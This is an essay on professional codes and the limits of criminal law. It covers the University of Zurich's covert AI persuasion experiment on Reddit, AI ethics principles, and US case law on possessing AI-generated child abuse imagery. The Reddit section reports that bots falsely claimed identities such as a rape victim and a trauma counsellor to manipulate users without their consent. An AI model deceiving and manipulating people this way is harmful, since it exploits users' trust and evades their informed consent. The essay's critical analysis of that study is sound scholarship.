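Luban's argument gives different answers in cases covered by the same duty of confidentiality. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 Minnesota case, a young man sued over injuries from a car crash. The defence's doctor found a swelling of his aorta that could have killed him and that his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers settled the claim without telling him. Like Armani, they kept a client's secret, but they were protecting money and their silence put his life at risk. By Luban's test, they acted wrongly and Armani probably did not.

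Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) attacks a different defence, that of renaming the act. His example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded criminals for the king and later beheaded the king and many others for the Revolution. Sanson could say that he was not killing people but carrying out sentences. A lawyer might likewise say that she does not mislead juries but represents her client zealously. Applbaum replies that the new description is true but does not make the old one false, so Sanson was still killing people and the killing still needed a justification.

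A role can therefore justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, but whether it does depends on what the role achieves and whether the people it harms have good reason to accept it. The Haucks arguably had such a reason, since any of them might one day have needed a lawyer who kept secrets, but Sanson's victims did not. So following the code is never the whole justification, even when the code is right. The New York appeals court that upheld the dismissal of the charge against Belge apparently agreed, warning that lawyers must also observe "basic human standards of decency".

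### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers also work under codes. At most universities, an ethics review board applies them by examining studies before they start. Participants must normally give informed consent, but the code permits some deception. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions on which a US board may waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers must debrief participants afterwards whenever possible.

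Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who persuades them to change it. Neither the users nor the moderators nor Reddit knew about the study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three conditions and counted how many of the AI's comments won a delta.

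| Condition | What the AI worked from | Comments that won a delta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses at the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community aligned | The post, using a model trained on earlier comments that won deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users (for comparison) | | 3% |

The AI comments did remarkably well, though these rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. The ordinary users also weren't a randomised control group. The difference between the personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so profiling people, probably the most intrusive part of the study, had no detectable benefit. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*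 printed the profiling prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the bots posted about 1,700 comments. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon shadow-banned, so nobody else could see their posts. The bots claimed to be, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no bot had. The researchers say they checked every comment for harm, so they evidently did not consider these false claims harmful.

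The draft makes the university ethics committee's decision seem clearer than it is. The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. They argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that people who knew about the experiment would not have behaved naturally.

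The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after complaining to the university and asking it to stop publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks "minimal" and declined to suppress the results. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and said that the forum's reaction was itself evidence of harm. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and in May they apologised and promised not to do it again, according to Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025).

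Defenders of codes can cite this case as a strong example of how private judgement misleads people who want something badly, even though the study went ahead after a committee reviewed it. The committee's advice was right, and so was the forum's rule. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so full compliance would have prevented the study. The researchers broke the rule because they believed the knowledge they would gain morally justified doing so.

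The case does count against treating a review as a moral clearance, because a committee can assess only what it foresees. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that as a committee member she would have asked whether the risk was low, whether another method would have worked, whether the knowledge justified proceeding without consent, and whether the participants would hear about it afterwards and could withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. Yet she admits that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist, which in her view probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

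The Zurich committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. The University of Zurich's guidance for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), requires researchers to explain any deception to participants as soon as they have collected the data, but it has no rule about asking an online community's moderators first.

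Facebook's "emotional contagion" study caused a similar outcry in 2014. According to CASTAC's *Ethics of User Experience Research*, the company's researchers, with input from academics at two universities, changed which posts nearly 700,000 people saw for a week, without telling them, to test whether moods spread through news feeds. Cornell University's review board had concluded that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment. Facebook thus had only a weak permission, in von Wright's sense, whereas a committee had at least considered the Zurich study. Users objected to both studies for much the same reason, that someone had experimented on them without asking. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), a study of public comments on the Facebook case, points out that the people most harmed by research are the least likely to have a voice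 in studies of research ethics.

Full ethical approval doesn't guarantee that the people studied will accept the research, either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval but retracted their paper and apologized after the community they had studied complained.

### AI principles and "ethics washing"

Lawyers and academic researchers have codes that an institution enforces, but codes in AI are more often principles that a company or expert group publishes. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Most endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed on what these words meant and how to put them into practice. A commitment to fairness is too vague to settle whether a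 developer should release a particular product.

Critics suspect that this vagueness is deliberate. They accuse companies of **ethics washing**, adopting principles to look responsible and keep binding laws away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, made this charge in 2019. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that the group watered it down under pressure from industry.

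Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) makes a more general criticism, which holds even if everyone is sincere. Medical ethics works as well as it does because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, have long experience putting principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers have little of this. Armani risked his career whichever way he chose, but an engineer who ignores her company's principles may risk nothing. A company can also rewrite its principles when they get in the way. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

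The evidence on whether principles change behaviour is thin and mostly discouraging. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students a series of hypothetical workplace dilemmas, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. The instruction made no observable difference to their answers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on how well they kept promises made to the US government in 2023. The average company earned only about half the available points, and 11 scored zero for protecting their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The scores reflect only what companies disclose, so some may do better in private. The scores also can't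 show what the companies would have done had they promised nothing.

Jaidka and Ahmed's results suggest that a rule can also be too simple for the conduct it governs. Many AI codes require developers to disclose that a user is talking to a machine. The Zurich bots clearly broke that rule, but Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure alone would not address how the bots built credibility. They want audits of how AI systems persuade people, as well as labels identifying those systems.

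None of this proves that people would do better without principles. Wang and her co-authors could mark the companies down only because the companies had made public promises, and private judgement leaves no such record. Checklists can help for a similar reason. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, and concluded that checklists could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support employees who were already raising concerns. Managers can easily overrule an engineer who says only that something feels wrong, but they at least have to explain themselves if she can point to an unfinished item on a list they approved.

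So the charge of ethics washing is strongest against codes that nobody enforces and that whoever wrote them can change at will. It is a weak argument against codes in general, and arguably supports stricter ones.

### What a code can settle

A good code settles what other people can expect, who decides in a dispute and what happens to those who break the rules. Following it is usually enough in ordinary cases, and a professional who reopened every question would hinder others and often be wrong. Raz's argument supports following a code as long as its authors judge better than the people who follow it. That condition can fail when a case is new or when the authors have an interest in the answer.

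People cannot judge whether a code is good by its own rules alone. The Lake Pleasant case raised the question of what the lawyers should have done if they had found one of the girls alive. The oath, as Armani remembered it, had no exception for that. The law professor Thomas Morgan told the 2007 conference that the case contributed to one of the main exceptions in American legal ethics today, which lets lawyers reveal a secret to prevent death or serious injury. He gave Freedman much of the credit. Supporters of the exception wanted to change the existing rules, so they could not rely on them and had to argue that leaving a girl to die would be wrong whatever a lawyer had sworn.

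A code also can't settle anything for people it doesn't cover. Someone who keeps synthetic abuse imagery at home is not acting as a lawyer, a researcher or an engineer. No professional body has written rules for him, so if he says he followed the rules, he can only mean the law.

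## The view that the law must leave some wrongs free

Someone who condemns adultery may still object to sending adulterers to prison. Philosophical liberals, who give individual freedom special weight, have turned this objection into a general principle that the state needs a better reason to punish a person than that he did something wrong. The US Supreme Court has applied a similar principle to what people read and watch at home. In August 2026 an appeals court relied on those rulings when it refused to revive one of four charges against a man accused of making, keeping and sharing AI-generated sexual imagery of children.

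### Mill's harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," Mill wrote. Neighbours who think a man is ruining his character may argue with him, plead with him or avoid his company, but may not have him arrested.

Mill defended the principle because he thought people would live better under it, not because he believed in natural rights. One of his reasons was that each adult knows and cares more about his own life than anybody else does. Another was that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it usually does so wrongly, because it follows its own likes and dislikes. He also valued "experiments of living", from which other people can learn. That last reason is a weak defence of a man who collects abuse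 imagery, since hardly anyone believes that others can learn from him. The argument about public interference is more relevant, because most people find such imagery so revolting that they would probably support a ban whether or not it prevented any harm, and Mill distrusted majorities that were so sure of their own dislikes.

The principle lets the state act before anyone gets hurt. Mill let it act against "a definite risk of damage", so he thought the law could punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not an ordinary man just for being drunk. In his best-known example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The two cases differ only in how close the harm is. US courts ask a similar question about imagery.

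Mill excluded children from his harm principle because others must protect them from their own choices as well as from injury. In any case, sexual abuse harms the child, so no reading of the principle protects the abuse or the trade in images that record it.

The harder problem is that nearly everything a person does affects somebody. Mill admitted that a man who drinks away his money may hurt his family and set a bad example. He replied that the law may punish the man for breaking a definite duty, such as feeding his children, but that society should put up with the vaguer injuries for the sake of freedom. People still disagree over which injuries are vague.

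### Harm, offence and harmless wrongdoing

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to make the principle precise in the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988). In his account, an act counts as harm for the purposes of criminal law only if it sets back another person's interests and violates her rights. A café owner who loses customers to a better café has suffered a setback, but his rival hasn't wronged him. If a woman breaks her promise to drive a friend to the airport, and the plane he misses crashes, she has wronged him but hasn't harmed him.

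Feinberg departed from a strict reading of Mill by allowing the law to prevent serious **offence** as well as harm. Offence includes disgust, shame, shock and other unpleasant states that one person wrongfully causes in another. He asked readers to imagine a bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting thing after another. The rider can't easily escape, so there is a case for a law against such conduct. The strength of that case depends on how intense the offence is, how easily people could avoid it, how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, and whether he could do it somewhere else. By these tests, there are good grounds for a law against displaying sexual pictures on a bus, but hardly any for a law against looking at them in private at home.

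Some people are deeply upset just to know that others look at such things. Feinberg took their distress seriously but did not think it could justify a criminal law. They are outraged because they think the act is wrong, not because anyone has mistreated them. If the state punished the act on their behalf, it would in practice be enforcing their morals.

Feinberg called the remaining category **harmless wrongdoing**, meaning acts that are wrong but harm nobody and violate nobody's rights. An example might be savouring a recording of a stranger's fatal accident. Feinberg accepted that such acts could be evil but did not think this was a good enough reason to make them crimes, though he allowed that a cautious liberal might give it a little weight. These are roughly the acts for which Waldron's right to do wrong is easiest to defend, because there is no victim whose claims could defeat it.

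Synthetic CSAM (child sexual abuse material that depicts no real child) kept at home doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories. If having it makes the owner more likely to abuse a child, or makes it harder for the police to find abused children, possession is harmful or seriously risky, and a liberal can support a ban without giving up the harm principle. If it does neither, and nobody else's rights are involved, possession is at worst harmless wrongdoing. A liberal who opposes a ban therefore has to argue that possession has neither effect, as well as defend the harm principle.

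### Why liberals fear the policing of thought

Mill put thought and feeling, which he called the "inward domain of consciousness", at the centre of what society must leave alone. Looking at a picture in private is close to thinking. If the state may punish a man because a picture feeds his bad desires, it's not obvious why it shouldn't also punish him for a diary, sketchbook or novel that does the same. Opponents such as the British judge Patrick Devlin doubted that any part of life was, in principle, too private for the criminal law.

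Enforcing a ban on private possession is a separate worry, because the police must search bedrooms and personal devices to find the evidence. They can't search everyone, so officials would choose whom to suspect. Liberals accept this intrusion and discretion when a search may rescue a child, but not when it can reveal only that somebody has vile tastes.

The comparison with thought has limits, because someone can copy, steal or forward an image file, which they can't do with a fantasy. A defender of private possession can answer that the law should punish the copying and forwarding instead. That answer works if investigators can catch people who share the material and keeping it does no harm on its own. US courts have largely adopted this approach for obscene material, but not for images of real children.

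### From *Stanley* to the PROTECT Act

The First Amendment to the US constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts treat films and pictures as speech. The Supreme Court has long excluded a few kinds of speech, including obscenity. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the August 2026 ruling, sets out the test for obscenity, which dates from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

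- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest (roughly, an unhealthy interest in sex).
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct, as the law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
- The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test considers offensiveness and lack of value but not harm, so US obscenity law was never purely Millian. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), the Supreme Court let states ban obscene films from cinemas even when only consenting adults were watching. Something closer to Mill's principle applies in private homes because of *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police with a warrant to search for evidence of illegal betting had found three reels of obscene film in Robert Stanley's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them.

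The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the books and films a man chooses when "alone in his own house" are none of the state's business, and that giving government "the power to control men's minds" is contrary to the American constitutional tradition. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, that such films might lead to sexual crimes, and that it needed to ban possession because intent to distribute was hard to prove. The Court rejected these arguments, but added in a footnote that there might be compelling reasons to ban possession of some other kinds of material.

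*Stanley* protects very little outside the home. Later rulings let the government punish people for selling obscene films, importing them for private use or carrying them across state lines. The Court said in one of these cases that a right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to have somebody supply it.

The Court found the first compelling reason in cases about real children. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold two films of children to an undercover police officer. The Court held that states may ban the sale of sexual images of real children whether or not the images are obscene. It reasoned that producers make such images by abusing children, that the images are a permanent record of the abuse and cause further harm as they circulate, and that sales give people a motive to produce more. It also considered the images of slight value at best.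 The obscenity test was the wrong one because the problem was the abuse of the child, which a film's artistic merit does not undo.

*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to the home. Police had found four photographs at Clyde Osborne's house, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed, because Georgia had tried to regulate Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for child pornography. It added that the images prolong the victim's suffering and that abusers use them to seduce other children. Marshall, who had written the opinion in *Stanley*, joined the dissent. A liberal can easily accept *Osborne*, since its reasons concern harm to people other than the owner.

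Computers then made it possible to produce images that no child had posed for. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that *Ferber* and *Osborne* could not support the provision because their reasoning depended on the abuse of real children, and that obscenity law could not support it because the ban was not limited to obscene images. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, warned that the wording could cover serious films about teenage sexuality, such as adaptations of *Romeo and Juliet*. The Court did not rule on a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children, which nobody had challenged, but it noted that the altered pictures affect those children's interests.

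Congress tried again in the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision bans obscene images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings and computer-generated images, and states that the minor need not exist. The ban is narrower than the one from 1996 because it requires obscenity, but it covers possession as well as production and distribution. Hall and Carpenter's (2026) petition to the Supreme Court, *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, describes their client's conviction under another part of the same provision over a hand-drawn cartoon that showed no real person.

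As Hyde summarises these rulings in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, states may ban the distribution of obscenity but not its private possession. They may ban both for images of real children, but a general ban on computer-generated images is too broad. These rules alone did not settle whether the government could punish someone for keeping at home an obscene image that depicted no real child.

| Material | Selling or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
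| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscene images of adults | Government may punish | Protected (*Stanley*) |
| Sexual images of real children, obscene or not | Government may punish (*Ferber*) | Government may punish (*Osborne*) |
| Images of no real child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
| Images of no real child, obscene | Government may punish as obscenity | The question in *Anderegg* |

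### *United States v. Anderegg*

The government says Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent suspected AI-generated abuse imagery to a minor's account. Investigators linked the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. The Independent reports that they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images. The Star's *US software engineer uses AI and creates trove of 'realistic images'* (2024) quotes Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, as saying, "Put simply, CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM."

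A federal grand jury indicted Anderegg on four counts: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. Anderegg asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss the possession count, arguing that *Stanley* protected what he kept at home. Peterson agreed in February 2025 but refused to dismiss the other three counts. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, where a three-judge panel unanimously upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026.

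The government narrowed the case with two concessions. It accepted that the images in the charges did not depict an actual child and that nobody could link them to one. It also told the judges that, on the possession count, it would rely only on Anderegg having the material at home. The court therefore decided only whether the constitution allowed that charge on those facts. It did not strike down the whole provision, and it had to assume that the allegations in the indictment were true.

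Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, first supposed that obscene synthetic CSAM was like any other obscene material and asked whether *Stanley* would then protect it. He then asked whether it was enough like CSAM depicting real children for *Osborne* to remove that protection.

On the first step, the government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Federal crimes often require a link to interstate commerce because Congress has no general power to punish crime, but that link usually has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The government was still trying to punish Anderegg for having something in his home.

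The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material depicting adults. This argument had some support, because in *United States v. Williams* (2008) the Supreme Court had described *Stanley* as a case about "obscene material involving adults". Lee thought the government was reading too much into those words, because *Stanley* had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed, and the sentence in *Williams* contrasted *Stanley* with *Osborne*, a case about real children. Lee's reading is fair, but others are possible, since the Court probably wasn't thinking about images of children at all when it decided *Stanley* in 1969.

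So *Stanley* applied unless the government had a compelling reason to override it. The government said its reason was the same as in *Osborne*, protecting real children, and gave four arguments.

#### Grooming

Abusers use obscene images to groom children, winning their trust and drawing them into sexual activity. Lee accepted that this was well known, and noted Congress's 1996 finding that the danger was the same whether the children in the images were real or computer-generated. But the Supreme Court had rejected this argument in 2002, saying that the government cannot ban material for adults just because it might reach children, or ban speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite time.

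That answer is easier to accept because the government can punish grooming directly. Anderegg still faces a charge for allegedly sending images to a minor. The possession charge would matter only against people who have not shown the material to a child. Most liberals would want evidence that a particular owner was dangerous before punishing him for what he might do with it.

#### Normalisation

The government also argued that people who spend time with AI-generated abuse imagery may come to see sexual activity with children as normal, and that this endangers real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court had demanded a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such imagery and abuse before the government could ban it on this ground. According to Lee, the government restated its old arguments instead of supplying that connection. He looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive.

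New evidence could revive this argument more easily than the other three. The Supreme Court did not rule out a connection in 2002, and a liberal who follows Mill would not either. Both ask how direct the risk is, as Mill did in his example of the corn dealer. But US courts may require more proof than Mill's "definite risk", because the First Amendment makes them especially wary of banning speech for what it might lead people to do.

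#### The market for real material

In *Osborne* the Supreme Court had let Ohio punish possession in order to shrink demand for images of real children. The government hoped to extend this reasoning to synthetic images. In 2002 the Court had called a version of this argument "somewhat implausible". It reasoned that if buyers accepted computer-generated images, these would drive the real ones out of the market, because few producers would run the risk of abusing real children.

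In its reply, the Court assumes that producers of abuse imagery behave like ordinary businesses, which would switch to a safer product. Someone who abuses a child for his own gratification and records it has no reason to switch. But this weakness in the reply doesn't justify a ban. The government would still need to show that synthetic imagery increases demand for real imagery, or at least that banning synthetic imagery reduces the amount of real imagery.

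#### The difficulty of prosecution

Finally, the government argued that AI-generated images now look so real that prosecutors will struggle to prove that any image shows an actual child. It said that people who possess images of real children could escape conviction by raising this doubt, and that investigators could waste time searching for children who do not exist. Lee replied that the Supreme Court had rejected an identical argument. The Court wrote in its 2002 ruling that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

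This argument has probably strengthened more over time than the others, because it depends on what the technology can do. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that technology might one day make laws against real abuse imagery impossible to enforce. In that case, he thought, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting some narrow category of lawful speech.

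A law might also ban realistic images but allow a defence for anyone who proves that no real child was involved. Thomas was open to a suitable defence of this kind. Kennedy, writing for the Court, was much more doubtful, because the defence would make people prove that their speech was lawful, and someone who possesses an image may not know where it came from. A law with this defence would not have helped the government against Anderegg, because the government had already conceded that no real child was depicted.

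### Judges who applied a rule they doubted

The Seventh Circuit followed the 2002 ruling because lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent even when they think it misguided. Lee wrote that the judges had "some misgivings" about applying that ruling to today's technology, and they did not find synthetic CSAM harmless or call Anderegg's alleged conduct acceptable. The government had pointed out that the Supreme Court, in 2025, described the internet of the early 2000s as little more than a prototype. But the Court had said in the same case that precedents don't lapse merely because technology has changed.

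Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar but not Judge Pryor, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He recalled the warnings by Thomas and by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in 2002, and cited experts who believe that what the two justices warned of may now be happening. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of suspected abuse imagery from online platforms, says that even images that depict no real child take up investigators' time and make it harder to identify real victims.

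In his concurrence, Lee also raised a possibility that the government had not argued. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee suggested that if AI models that produce synthetic imagery depend on images of real children, they might affect demand for the real material, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. He thought the record was too thin to decide the point.

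The child-protection group PACT welcomed the concurrence. Its *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* emphasises that AI-generated imagery "is not created in a vacuum", because the models learn from existing images. That is true of all such models, but the argument is much stronger against a model trained on abuse imagery than against one trained only on lawful pictures. It also seems stronger against whoever trains or distributes the model than against a person who keeps its output.

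### What the ruling left punishable

Anderegg still faces charges for producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government appealed only the dismissal of the possession count, so the appeals court did not need to rule on the other charges. If a jury convicts him on those, he could go to prison for a long time.

The protection for keeping synthetic CSAM at home is also limited. It would not cover images of a real, identifiable child, including an innocent photograph that someone has made sexual, because the court relied on the concession that no actual child was involved. *Stanley* does not protect selling such material or giving it to others. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another appeals court distinguished receiving obscene material through the channels of commerce from possessing it. So a man who downloads such images might still be charged with receiving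 them, even though the government could not charge him with keeping them at home.

This is an odd place to draw the line if the reason for it is freedom of thought. Making an image and showing it to nobody seems even closer to private thought than keeping an image that somebody else made, but so far the law allows the government to punish making such images, even though it protects keeping them. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* should also protect someone who makes obscene images at home purely for himself. Anderegg would be a poor test of that question because the government says he shared his images.

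Feinberg's categories fit the result better. Sending the images to a child is harmful on almost any account, and distributing them exposes other people to risks that the sender can't control. The case for harm is weakest for possession, the only charge that the court refused to allow. But the courts reached that result by following *Stanley*, which protects possession only inside the home, rather than by measuring harm.

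### Should the Supreme Court change the law?

Several legal writers think the Supreme Court should at least reconsider. Before either court ruled on Anderegg's case, Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, called for an urgent reassessment of *Free Speech Coalition*. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated abuse imagery on today's scale, and that its reasons therefore deserve another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography. The exception in the title is presumably the one *Stanley* made for private possession.

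Their proposals could lead to different laws. If the Court abandoned *Free Speech Coalition*, the government might be able to ban images that are not obscene, including some with serious artistic value. If it abandoned *Stanley*, the government could also prosecute people for keeping obscene images of adults. A narrower option is to keep both rulings and hold that protecting children is a compelling reason to exclude obscene synthetic CSAM from *Stanley*, much as *Osborne* excluded images of real children. The footnote in *Stanley* leaves room for this. The Court would still have to explain what the compelling reason is when no child took part, which would be hard without better evidence than the government offered in *Anderegg*.

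Lyons is right that the technology has changed, but the change affects some of the 2002 Court's reasons more than others. Realistic images strengthen the argument about prosecution, and large numbers of them strengthen the argument about investigators' time. Neither weakens the principle that the state should not punish people for their private thoughts. Someone who accepts that principle can agree with Lyons that the old ruling needs to be re-examined and still expect it to survive.

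The case for restraint relies partly on the powers the government already has. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, called the trial judge's decision a timely reminder that the First Amendment limits even efforts to punish speech that is harmful to children. But because the other charges went ahead, she concluded that the government has enough tools to bring accused offenders to justice. On this view, the courts would weaken everyone's protection for private reading to gain one more charge against people whom prosecutors can usually convict of something else.

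Pfefferkorn's argument is persuasive for a defendant like Anderegg, who allegedly made the images and sent them to a child. It is weaker for someone caught with a large collection and no evidence of how he got it. Prosecutors could not easily prove that he produced, received or distributed the images, so possession might be the only charge left. How much this matters depends on how common and how dangerous such people are, and on whether the government can keep punishing private production. A ruling that extended *Stanley* to production at home would remove one of the tools Pfefferkorn relies on.

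Pfefferkorn's earlier paper, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains that obscenity and CSAM depicting real children both lack constitutional protection, but for different reasons. Monaco's slogan obscures this. Prosecutors can't treat AI-generated imagery as a record of abuse, because US law requires them to prove either that a real child is involved or that the material is obscene. Online platforms, which must report CSAM to the authorities, probably won't distinguish AI-generated imagery from imagery of real children and will report both. This is a real problem with the present system, but banning home possession would not obviously reduce it. The platforms would still send the same reports, and someone would still have to check whether there was a real child to rescue.

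Legislators have tried to close the gap. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes a state bill that copied the obscenity test to try to satisfy the First Amendment. The magazine objected that this would not be enough, because *Stanley* also protects possessing obscene material at home. The Seventh Circuit later reached the same conclusion about the federal provision.

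Not every federal judge agrees. The Justice Department press release *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports that a jury convicted an Ohio man, Cody Prater, of receiving and possessing AI-generated abuse imagery as well as images of real children. Prater had challenged the indictment on First Amendment grounds before trial, and the judge refused to dismiss it. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, so this is not yet a conflict between appeals courts, which is what most often persuades the Supreme Court to take a case. But the Court also takes notice when an appeals court holds a federal law unconstitutional, even on narrow facts.

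Under the ordinary rules, the government had 14 days to ask the Seventh Circuit to rehear *Anderegg* and 90 days, until 23 November 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review it. Courts can extend both deadlines, and a request for rehearing delays the Supreme Court deadline. It is unclear whether the government has requested rehearing or review. On 10 November, Calvert was still urging the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Unless the Seventh Circuit or the Supreme Court changes the ruling, a defendant in Wisconsin can rely on a constitutional protection that a court in Ohio may deny.

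## The view that the law may punish wrongs that harm no one

In England, someone can go to prison for keeping synthetic CSAM at home. Supporters of such laws usually argue that the material leads to harm, but they could also appeal to **legal moralism**, the view that an act's immorality can by itself be a reason to make it a crime. The best-known defence of this view came out of a dispute about a very different crime, sex between men.

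In 1954 the British government appointed the Wolfenden Committee to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. As the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart recounts in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the committee reported in September 1957 and recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. It thought the criminal law should preserve public order and decency, protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and guard the young and other vulnerable people against exploitation and corruption. It held that a realm of private morality and immorality beyond this was, "in brief and crude terms, not the law's business". The committee added that it did not mean to condone private immorality, so in effect it offered gay men something like Waldron's right to do wrong.

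### Devlin's reply to Wolfenden

Patrick Devlin, then a High Court judge, opposed the committee's principle in a lecture in March 1959. According to The New York Review of Books, he had himself given the committee evidence in favour of reform, and could not remember ever sending anyone to prison in such a case. He had planned to work out what else would have to change if English law followed the principle consistently. But while preparing the lecture he went back to Mill's *On Liberty*, which he had never read in full, and lost his "simple faith" in Mill's ideas.

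Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, realised how much existing law would be abolished by the principle that the law exists only to protect individuals. On that principle, the law should let people give up its protection. But a murderer cannot defend himself by showing that his victim asked to die, although such a killer is no danger to people who want to live. Devlin concluded that the killer offends against society, which requires everyone to respect the sanctity of life.

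Hart argued that the law may protect people from themselves without enforcing morals. Devlin replied that the wish to protect people from their own choices is itself a moral sentiment, and The New York Review of Books agreed. That may be true, but a law that saves somebody's life differs from one that protects nobody.

Devlin's main argument is that people can form a society only if they share ideas about how to live as well as how to govern themselves. England, for example, had built its family life on monogamy, and anyone who wanted to live there had to accept that. If a society needs a shared morality as much as a government, he argued, it may use the law to defend both. He compared suppressing vice to suppressing treason, and said nobody could set a limit in advance on how far the law might go in either case. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but if half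 the population did the same, the state would have good reason to intervene.

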